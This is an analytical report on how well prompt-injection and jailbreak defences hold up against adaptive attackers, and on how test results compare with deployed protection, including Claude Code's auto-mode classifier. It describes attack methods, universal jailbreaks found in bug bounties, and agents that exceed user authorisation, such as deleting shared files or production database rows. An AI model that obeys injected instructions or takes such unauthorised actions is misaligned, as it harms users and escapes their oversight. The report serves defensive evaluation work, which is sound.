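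The static success rate comes from a single fixed attack, while the adaptive rate is the share of scenarios in which the program found at least one working attack in up to 800 attempts. Some of the increase is therefore due to persistence. In the scenarios where it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program typically needed 13 attempts without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. PIGuard more than tripled the number of attempts needed, which could help if real attackers give up sooner than the program did.

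### Six rounds of feedback

The search program was given a lot of help, including the filters' confidence scores. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker attacker. Its program writes an injection, is told only how many times it worked, and revises it over six rounds. It is not told which defence it faces or what the user has asked for, and the same injection has to work for several different requests.

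The table gives results on GPT-4o-mini for 389 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Without a defence, the static attack succeeded 59 percent of the time, based on combining the published rates for different kinds of task, and AutoDojo succeeded 52 percent of the time. AutoDojo's rate was slightly lower because the researchers required its injections to differ from the examples it started with.

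| Defence | Success, static attack | Success, AutoDojo | Reduction, static attack | Reduction, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 100% | 47% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 79% | 36% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 88% | 71% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 96% | 88% |

PIGuard and DataFilter lost more than half their effect. Protect AI lost about 20 percent, within the planning rule's range, and DRIFT lost about 8 percent. DRIFT plans which tools the agent will need and checks each later action against the plan, so an injection can fail even if it doesn't look suspicious.

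A defence's score against adaptive attacks still depends on the attacker and the model. Given the same number of attempts, AutoDojo beat PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini 28.0 percent of the time, while the best of four earlier attack programs did so 18.1 percent of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo beat the same filter only 4.6 percent of the time. Doubling its rounds from six to twelve raised its success rate on GPT-4o-mini to 30.8 percent. But when Ma and colleagues also gave it PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell to 23.4 percent. They think it optimised for getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored.

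The user's request also made a large difference. AutoDojo beat PIGuard 17 percent of the time when users spelled out the action they wanted and all its details, and 54 percent of the time when they told the agent to do whatever a document asked. The second kind of request lets the attacker present the injection as ordinary information, which leaves the filter no instruction to detect. The 54 percent figure comes from only 24 cases, and one of three task sets in a second benchmark didn't show the pattern. Still, a company whose employees delegate whole to-do lists should not rely on a score from a test that uses precise requests.

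### Checking where a value came from

The defences that held up best in *AutoDojo* track how information flows through the agent. CaMeL uses one language model to write a program from the user's request alone. A second model reads outside documents but cannot call tools. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks where every argument came from and whether a policy allows that source. ROPE, a similar defence, blocks a call if a sensitive value, such as a payment's recipient, comes from untrusted content.

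However many times an attacker rewords an email, its contents still came from an email. If the policy lets only the user name a recipient, a more persuasive message doesn't help. Ma and colleagues conclude that rewording alone cannot defeat CaMeL or ROPE as long as the policies are correct. Nasr and colleagues had left CaMeL and similar designs out of their search tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios, since these agents decide which steps to take before reading any outside text.

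But writing a correct policy can be difficult. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the bill contains the genuine account number, but it is also where an attacker would put a false one. A policy that rejects every account number from a document would block the payment, while accepting them all would let the attacker choose the account.

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in the AgentDojo tests, but it reduced ordinary task performance the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues did not run it on the second benchmark, where it would have needed many new policies. Earlier researchers had found that it completed none of the tasks there, so its attack success rate of zero is little evidence that it protects against attacks. ROPE reduced task performance on AgentDojo by at most 7 percentage points. Four of the six people who wrote *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, so an independent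 test would be valuable.

### Twenty-five rounds or 277

A test can use an adaptive attacker and still stop too soon. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) placed three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had another language model try to extract them. The attacking model sent ten attacks per round and used the five most successful to plan the next round. One defence, which the researchers call a sandwich defence, put security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions. It differs from the sandwich defence that repeats the user's task.

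This defence had a leak rate of 0.4 percent over 25 rounds, and the worst leak was a short phrase from the instructions. Over 277 rounds, the rate was 3.8 percent, and the worst leak was severe enough to have included all three secrets. The paper defines the leak rate as a share of rounds, but even one leak in 25 rounds would be 4 percent. The rates make sense only as shares of attacks, which means 1 leak in 250 attacks and about 105 in 2,770.

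Protection, measured as the share of attacks that failed, fell from 99.6 to 96.2 percent. That is a relative drop of only 3 percent, but leaks became more than nine times as common and the attacker probably got everything it wanted. If attacks were independent, the initial 1 leak in 250 would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to 2.2 percent. The later rate was 3.8 percent, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

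Against every defence that eventually failed, the attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then extracted nearly all the secrets in a single round. This happened in round 39 for a defence that screened incoming messages and in round 277 for the sandwich defence. A tester who extended the trend from the first 25 rounds would not have predicted either leak. The exact round numbers are less reliable than this pattern, because each comes from one campaign, which the researchers stopped at its first severe leak.

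One defence, a simple program that blocked any answer containing text from the chatbot's instructions, had no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. But the researchers' scoring program also looked for exact text, so a secret in code or spelled out letter by letter could have got past the filter without being counted as a leak, as they acknowledge. Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells this kind of testing and recommends its own product in the paper.

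### One message or a conversation

Attackers can also adapt within a single conversation, for example by getting a model to help with something harmless and then asking for more. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report, compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 closed models from five developers. The tests included about 30,000 single messages and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Cisco sells guardrails, so it benefits if buyers think that models are unsafe without them.

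Cisco reports in its summary that attack success rates on the 15 models ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 percent for single messages and from 7.89 to 88.30 percent for conversations. On Gemini 3 Pro, the rate was 55 percentage points higher in conversations. But on Amazon's Nova Lite it was 35 points lower, according to DIGIT, and on Nova 2 Lite it fell from 34.05 percent for single messages to 7.89 percent for conversations, the lowest conversation rate of the 15 models. Amazon's Nova Micro was also much more vulnerable to single messages than to conversations, according to a press report reposted on longform.social.

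An attacker who can hold a conversation can also stop after one message, so allowing more turns cannot weaken the best possible attack. These reversals probably arose because the multi-turn test left out some attacks that worked well on the Amazon models, or because the two tests differed in other ways. The higher of the two rates is the safer planning figure.

Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 points in either direction. No fixed discount on the single-message score would have been right for both Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite, and a buyer who compared models by that score alone would have ranked some of them wrongly.

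### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Persistence helps even an attacker who learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If protection falls from 85 percent to 65 percent, the middle of the planning rule's range, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts rises from 80 percent to almost 99 percent.

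| Share of attempts stopped | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 98.7% | over 99.9% |
| 85% | 80.3% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 99.8% | 2.0% | 18.1% |

An organisation that anticipates repeated attacks should expect at least one to succeed whether its defence stops 85 or 65 percent of them, so the difference may matter less than it seems. To keep the chance of a successful attack in ten independent attempts below 10 percent, a defence would have to stop about 99 percent of attempts.

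### Testing the formula on Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that an attacker on a prompt injection benchmark had a 0.2 percent chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0 percent chance with 15. The formula predicts 3.0 percent for 15 attempts. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even the lowest single-attempt rate that rounds to 0.2 percent would predict 2.2 percent.

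The benchmark builds on a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran to test how vulnerable agents are to hidden instructions. Anthropic helped develop it, along with the security company Gray Swan, two government institutes and other AI developers. It covers 28 scenarios and consists of 1,130 attacks that the developers selected because they worked on several models. None of these attacks adapts to Opus 5, so the rates mostly show the effect of persistence. Anthropic tested its models without additional safeguards.

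The formula also predicts too many successes for other models. The first three rows of the table come from the same benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the rates for Opus 4.5, which come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports the rates for Opus 4.6, which come from tests where the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

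| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts help less when successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose that 10 percent of attempts succeed on average. If every scenario has the same 10 percent rate, an attacker who makes ten attempts succeeds at least once in 65 percent of scenarios. But if attacks always work in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest, the attacker succeeds in 10 percent of scenarios, however many attempts they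 make.

A small concentration of successful attacks in some scenarios is enough to explain the result for Opus 5. If attacks worked 5.6 percent of the time in one of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 27, the average success rate would be 0.2 percent for one attempt and about 2.1 percent for 15. After 100 attempts it would be no more than 3.6 percent, because attacks could succeed in only one scenario, whereas the formula gives 18 percent. The real pattern may be less extreme.

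Anthropic's tests of computer use, in which the model operates a graphical interface, show this concentration. An adaptive attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54 percent) succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios. Instead, all the successes came in one scenario, where about 7.5 percent of attempts succeeded.

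Neither 0.54 nor 7.5 percent is a good planning figure for every buyer. In a deployment like the vulnerable scenario, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 69 percent of the time. In one like the other 13 scenarios, even 200 attempts might all fail. Successful attacks were less unevenly spread in coding, where they occurred in 13 of 40 scenarios, although the formula would have predicted about 27. An additional safeguard that inspects tool results reduced the number of scenarios with successful attacks from 13 to 4.

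The formula can also predict too few successes, because it assumes the attacker never learns. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the static attack had a success rate of zero, so the formula predicts that repeating it would never work. But after six rounds of revision, AutoDojo's injections succeeded 28 percent of the time.

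## What do measurements from real use show?

All of these attack rates come from tests. Very few organisations have published measurements of the same defence both in a test and in use. The two best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which was measuring its own products, and neither is a clean comparison.

More often, the defence has not been measured in real use. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching guardrail caught 69 percent of the violations in a set of 29 cases, many of them written to evade it. The paper warns that this result shows how the guardrail fails, but not how often it would fail on real traffic, which nobody has tested.

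### One classifier, two sets of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* comes closest to a paired measurement. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the coding agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards a bad decision. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding.

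Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by deleting shared files. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to an outside destination.

| | Harmless real calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
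|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The full classifier detected 94.3 percent of the synthetic attempts but 83 percent of the real actions. This relative fall of 12 percent is slightly less than the planning rule's smallest cut, but the share of dangerous actions missed tripled. The odds of detection fell by a factor of 3.4, within the range of 2.4 to 3.8 that the rule implies for a reported detection rate of 85 percent.

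Fifty-two cases are too few to decide which form of discount fits better. A miss rate of 17 percent means that about nine of the 52 actions were missed, and the 95 percent confidence interval is about 9 to 30 percent. The relative fall in detection could therefore be from about 4 to 25 percent.

The two sets also contain different behaviours. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user's consent is probably less often in doubt when an agent tries to send passwords to a stranger's server. The classifier might therefore have missed just as many overeager actions if Anthropic had invented the examples, in which case the gap is weak evidence of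 a difference between tests and real use.

The way Anthropic collected the real cases could also bias the result. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to compare designs, so the 17 percent probably makes auto mode look somewhat better than it is. Anthropic still calls the figure "the honest number" and advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

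Adding the second stage reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate on real actions by about 10 percentage points, almost as much as the gap of about 11 points between the synthetic and real sets. A buyer who compared a test of the first stage alone with live results from both stages would see detection fall from 98.2 to 83 percent and could easily mistakenly attribute the whole fall to deployment.

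Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently stress-tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which are harder than ordinary use.

The number of actions a classifier blocks in production is a poor measure of how reliably it detects dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at its customer Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if the false-positive rate is 0.4 percent and false alarms are independent, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10 percent chance of at least one denial. The classifier could therefore have produced the same figure whether it stopped many dangerous actions or none.

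### Auto mode and human approval

Before making auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with the existing safeguard, in which the user approves each risky action. The counts from its study of 1,053 paid testers show how much the two safeguards overlapped on dangerous commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
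| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so the testers would have stopped only six more. They also became less careful as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

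The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which may have made them more careful than usual. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so we can't tell from that figure alone how many dangerous commands people would catch.

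Anthropic also measured harm in real sessions, which is closer to what an operator wants to know. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database.

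If the safety systems flag the same share of sessions in both modes, auto mode sessions had 62 percent less serious harm of this kind. But if they flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be more common in auto mode, at 7.2 sessions per 10,000 compared with 6.3 in manual mode. Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often because the agent can work for longer without stopping. The people who chose manual approval may also have been doing riskier work.

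Even a fair comparison would only show how auto mode compares with a distracted human when the agent does something harmful. Those cases usually involve no attacker, so the result would not be a detection rate for attacks.

To test auto mode against more hostile behaviour, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier using some of the successful attacks, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of those it had previously missed, though it missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns that 7 percent is not an estimate of the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

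Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested agents on 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. However, the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09 percent, or about two in 2,160 attempts, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to prevent. The test is more informative about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's own automatic review lowered attack success from 19.0 to 5.8 percent, a cut of 69 percent.

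Willison, who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents for 2026, writes that he would love to believe Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation. The Trajectory Labs test does not settle whether it has, because the attackers developed their injections against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to auto mode.

### Robustness and refusals in different systems

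Anthropic has also published test results and live data for Constitutional Classifiers, which are guardrails meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers write a constitution, which is a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content, and use a language model to generate the classifiers' training examples from it. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all of the forbidden questions in a field.

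In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype in a bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

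The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time with them. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant.

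No single system had both the prototype's thousands of hours of testing and the later version's low refusal rate. The later version had faced only automated attacks. The researchers also applied the later version's methods to the prototype's broader constitution, and the resulting system refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. It resisted a sample of the bug bounty attacks better than the prototype had, but the attackers had written them for the prototype.

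In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude with the new classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got Claude to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then succeeded, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that was borderline universal.

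The challenge result doesn't contradict the 4.4 percent figure, which was an average over a set of prepared attacks. The challenge tested whether anyone could find a method that worked on every question. The average is more useful to a company worried about large numbers of casual attempts, while a company worried about a single determined group would learn more from the challenge.

The challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

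Deployment can also introduce faults outside the classifier. During the bug bounty, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which could send up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test that counted only the classifier's decisions would have recorded the answer as blocked.

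### Live refusals without a live miss rate

The next generation of these classifiers provides the best direct comparison between a test and live traffic, but only for refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems. It defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got answers to more than five target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

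| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for questions and answers | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The researchers set the thresholds of the previous generation and the single classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with an AI system. On Anthropic's own traffic, the two defences refused 0.073 and 0.038 percent, which is 27 and 62 percent less than in the test. The live rates differed by almost a factor of two despite the same test setting. Adding a standard allowance for extra false alarms would have made both estimates less accurate.

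The final system's 0.050 percent refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shadow deployment, a system runs alongside the live service and records what it would have done, usually without affecting users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, in which case the false-positive rate was lower.

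The month of live traffic did not produce a miss rate, for the same reason that production logs cannot produce one. Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on paid attackers for evidence on misses, and those results are less conclusive than the table suggests. If the final system were no better than the two-stage one, attackers would find an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none almost half the time.

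The results also depended on who was attacking. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer in as much detail as an unprotected model. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. Nobody reported a universal jailbreak for the final system, but attackers spent about 1,700 hours on it, less than half the estimated effort in the public challenge.

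### The case that tests exaggerate the danger

Some researchers think security tests generally make AI systems look less safe than they are in use. On this view, a discount for deployment may be unnecessary, because real attacks are rare, most attackers are weak, and a deployed model has other safeguards.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make the argument from rarity with a simple cost model. They have in mind classifiers such as fraud and malware detectors, which developers can harden against attack at some cost in everyday accuracy. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks and *z* the accuracy lost by hardening. The model assumes that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, while the hardened one handles attacks as well as any other input. If all errors cost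 the same, and ignoring the extra cost of training, hardening is worthwhile only if

*z* < *pA*.

For a classifier that is 95 percent accurate and receives one attack in every 100 inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary error. If it costs *c* times as much, the condition becomes

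*z* < *cpA* / (1 − *p* + *cp*).

If an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, hardening the same classifier is worthwhile even if it loses almost 48 points of accuracy. If only one input in 100,000 is an attack, the limit falls to about 0.1 points, even if each attack does that much harm. Whether to harden the classifier depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do.

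The rarity of attacks is a good reason for some companies to spend less on defences, but it isn't a reason to raise the planning figure for effectiveness. A filter that stops 70 percent of attacks stops the same share whether there are ten a year or 10,000, although expected losses are lower when there are fewer. Rarity also makes false alarms harder to justify. Shire and Kim tested a detector on 1,472 harmless inputs chosen to be difficult. Even when they used those same inputs to choose the threshold, the detector wrongly flagged at least 15.5 percent of them when set to catch half of the attacks.

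Attackers' limited access is a stronger argument, because it can make a larger share of attacks fail. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that researchers give attackers too much access and require each defence to work almost perfectly on its own. They examine a published attack on a system for detecting improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse with full access to the detection model, who makes extra record requests to disguise an improper one.

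When the attacker knew all of the hospital's access records, the attack reached its target 77 percent of the time, and all the covering requests went unnoticed. When the attacker knew only some of the records, the attack reached its target 70 percent of the time, and 25 percent of the covering requests went unnoticed. The critics calculated that even the attacker with partial knowledge had to know about 24,700 requests in a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140. Anyone with enough access to get the rest could probably bypass the detector altogether.

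Eykholt and colleagues also point out that attackers have to explore a system before they can exploit it. This usually takes many unusual queries, which an operator can detect and block. The adaptive attacks on AI defences often needed dozens or hundreds of attempts, so an attacker using a single account might be blocked before succeeding.

But this protection is weaker when attackers can practise elsewhere. Someone who wants to attack a company's email assistant may be able to subscribe to the same product, or test injections on a similar model, without sending that company anything. In the Trajectory Labs test, injections developed against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 19 percent of the time on another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it ran without its automatic review.

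### What attackers put on the web

There is also direct evidence that most prompt injections in the wild are weak. Google searched for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, which archives two to three billion web pages each month. Most of the initial matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and had people review the results.

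Many of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries, or instructions telling AI agents to go away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were mostly simple experiments by individual site owners. Google did not find significant numbers of attacks using the more advanced methods that security researchers had published.

In a revised version of their survey, Khodayari and colleagues count about 15,300 such injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly ten pages per million addresses searched. To test how models respond, they ran 5,200 experiments on 13 models, presenting the pages in four formats. Some smaller models followed up to 8 percent of the injections when the page was plain text, and fewer when the format kept more of the page's structure.

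At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would meet a page with an injection about once every 100 days. If it followed 8 percent of them, it would follow one about every three and a half years, and that injection might only change the agent's tone. In an adaptive test, by contrast, a search program beat undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario. A planning figure based on that result would greatly overstate the danger from the average web page.

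These surveys cover only part of the problem, and the threat is changing. Google's archive leaves out most social media and any page behind a login. Malicious injections in the archive rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple them in a year if it continued. Google does not publish the counts behind the increase. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as AI agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

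Other safeguards, such as a sandbox that limits the files and networks an agent can reach, can prevent damage even if a filter misses an attack, but many users run agents without them. An SC Media article written from the perspective of the security company Sophos reports that sandboxing is off by default in most of the software used to run agents. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. It also found that almost half of active command-line users had created a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

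A test that leaves out all other safeguards will be too pessimistic for a carefully configured system and about right for many others. Operators can check which case applies, because they know which safeguards they have turned on, but they have much less control over who attacks.

### Average attackers and targeted ones

An average over real attacks can be a poor guide to losses, even when it is reassuring. The web surveys mostly found injections that anyone's agent might read. A targeted attacker chooses an organisation, finds out what its assistant can do, and writes an injection that looks like a normal invoice or meeting request. The attacker then sends it directly to the assistant, so the rarity of injections on the web does not protect the organisation from this attack.

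Suppose a company's email assistant receives 1,000 attacks in a year, 990 copied from public lists and 10 written by people who have studied the company. Its filter stops 99 percent of the copied attacks and 40 percent of the targeted ones.

| | Copied attacks | Targeted attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Stopped | 980 | 4 | 984 |
| Missed | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Loss per missed attack | $100 | $100,000 | |
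| Total loss | $1,000 | $600,000 | $601,000 |

In use, the filter detects 98.4 percent of attacks, far more than the 85 percent it might have detected in a test with harder attacks. Targeted attacks make up only 1 percent of the total but cause more than 99 percent of the losses, so comparing the two detection rates alone would wrongly suggest that the test had exaggerated the danger.

The average would also be a poor indicator of a growing threat. If targeted attacks doubled to 20, the detection rate would fall only from 98.4 to 97.8 percent, while the company's losses would almost double, to about $1.2 million.

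## How should a test be designed to predict deployed protection?

A test predicts deployed protection only if its attackers, system and ordinary traffic resemble those in deployment. A tester can work towards this in six steps, taken in order because later choices depend on earlier ones.

### Step 1: name the attacker and the harm

Before collecting any attacks, the tester should write down who is attacking, what they can do and which outcome counts as harm. For the email assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who can send any number of emails but can't change the assistant's instructions, and the harm might be private information leaving the mailbox. Otherwise a company might measure protection against one kind of attacker and rely on it against another, for example by testing with copied attacks when it fears targeted ones.

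The description should include what the attacker knows, because two tests "with adaptive attackers" may have little in common. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use "adaptive" to mean either that the attacker knows which defence they face or that the attacker revises the attack after each attempt. AutoDojo, for example, revised its injections but had no information about the defence.

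A tester can also make the attacker too strong. Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the attackers in its adaptive tests practise on the scenarios used for scoring and get many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment, and each attempt raises their risk of being caught. A company that expects weaker attackers can reasonably test with weaker ones, as long as it reports that choice.

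### Step 2: test the whole system as people will use it

The tester should attack the complete assistant, with the model, permissions and confirmation settings it will have in use, because the system around a component can make that component more or less effective. For example, Claude Code's auto mode falls back to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A test of the classifier alone would miss this fallback, and the human who takes over may be the weaker safeguard, as the paid testers were in Anthropic's study.

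The test must also run the same attacks on the same system without the defence, to show how many would have failed anyway. This control doesn't have to be a realistic deployment. Anthropic, for example, tested browser attacks in its Claude Cowork product with auto mode and with no safeguards, although Cowork never runs without safeguards.

### Step 3: hold out attacks by source and by date

The test attacks should come from collections the developer did not use, because a detector can learn to recognise features of a particular collection instead of features of attacks. Some should also be newer than the defence, so the developer can't have trained on them. Buyers rarely know what a vendor trained on, but they can usually find out when a version was released.

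Suppose a filter released in March detects 92 percent of attacks published before then, but 74 percent of those published between April and June. The lower figure is probably the better guide to its detection rate in July. But a recent publication date is not enough on its own, because a new attack may be an old one with different wording.

He et al. separated their training and test data by training agents on one benchmark, AgentDyn, and testing them on another, AgentDojo, with different user requests and attacks that had not appeared in training. Trajectory Labs likewise did not share its prompt injection scenarios with Anthropic. This separation is temporary, because once a vendor has studied its failures on a set of scenarios, those scenarios become development data for the next version.

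### Count techniques, not prompts

A large set of held-out attacks can still cover very few techniques. Suppose 910 of 1,000 test emails pretend that the user's task is finished and then introduce a new task, while the other 90 use nine different techniques, ten emails each. A filter that stops the 910 and none of the others blocks 91 percent of the emails but only one of the ten techniques. An attacker can get past it by using almost any other technique.

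He and colleagues studied this problem in training. Developers often harden an agent by attacking it with an automated tool and training it to resist the injections that work. The researchers ran two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and collected 4,282. They then trained the model on each collection and attacked it in three new ways.

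A second version of the experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, for which the two collections were nearly the same size, and tested two training methods. Supervised training teaches the agent to copy correct actions, while reinforcement learning rewards it for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks broke.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
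|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference, 11 against 19, was bigger than two tasks. If we treat the two groups of 40 as separate samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers picked them because simple attacks had already succeeded there. The experiment gives no sign that thousands of extra attacks helped, though it doesn't prove that more attacks make a defence worse.

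He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few techniques. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could meet this requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To measure variety in technique, He and colleagues had a language model explain how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details of the task. They reduced these explanations to a small set of recurring techniques. A language model then rated how fully those techniques explained attacks from an unseen collection, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

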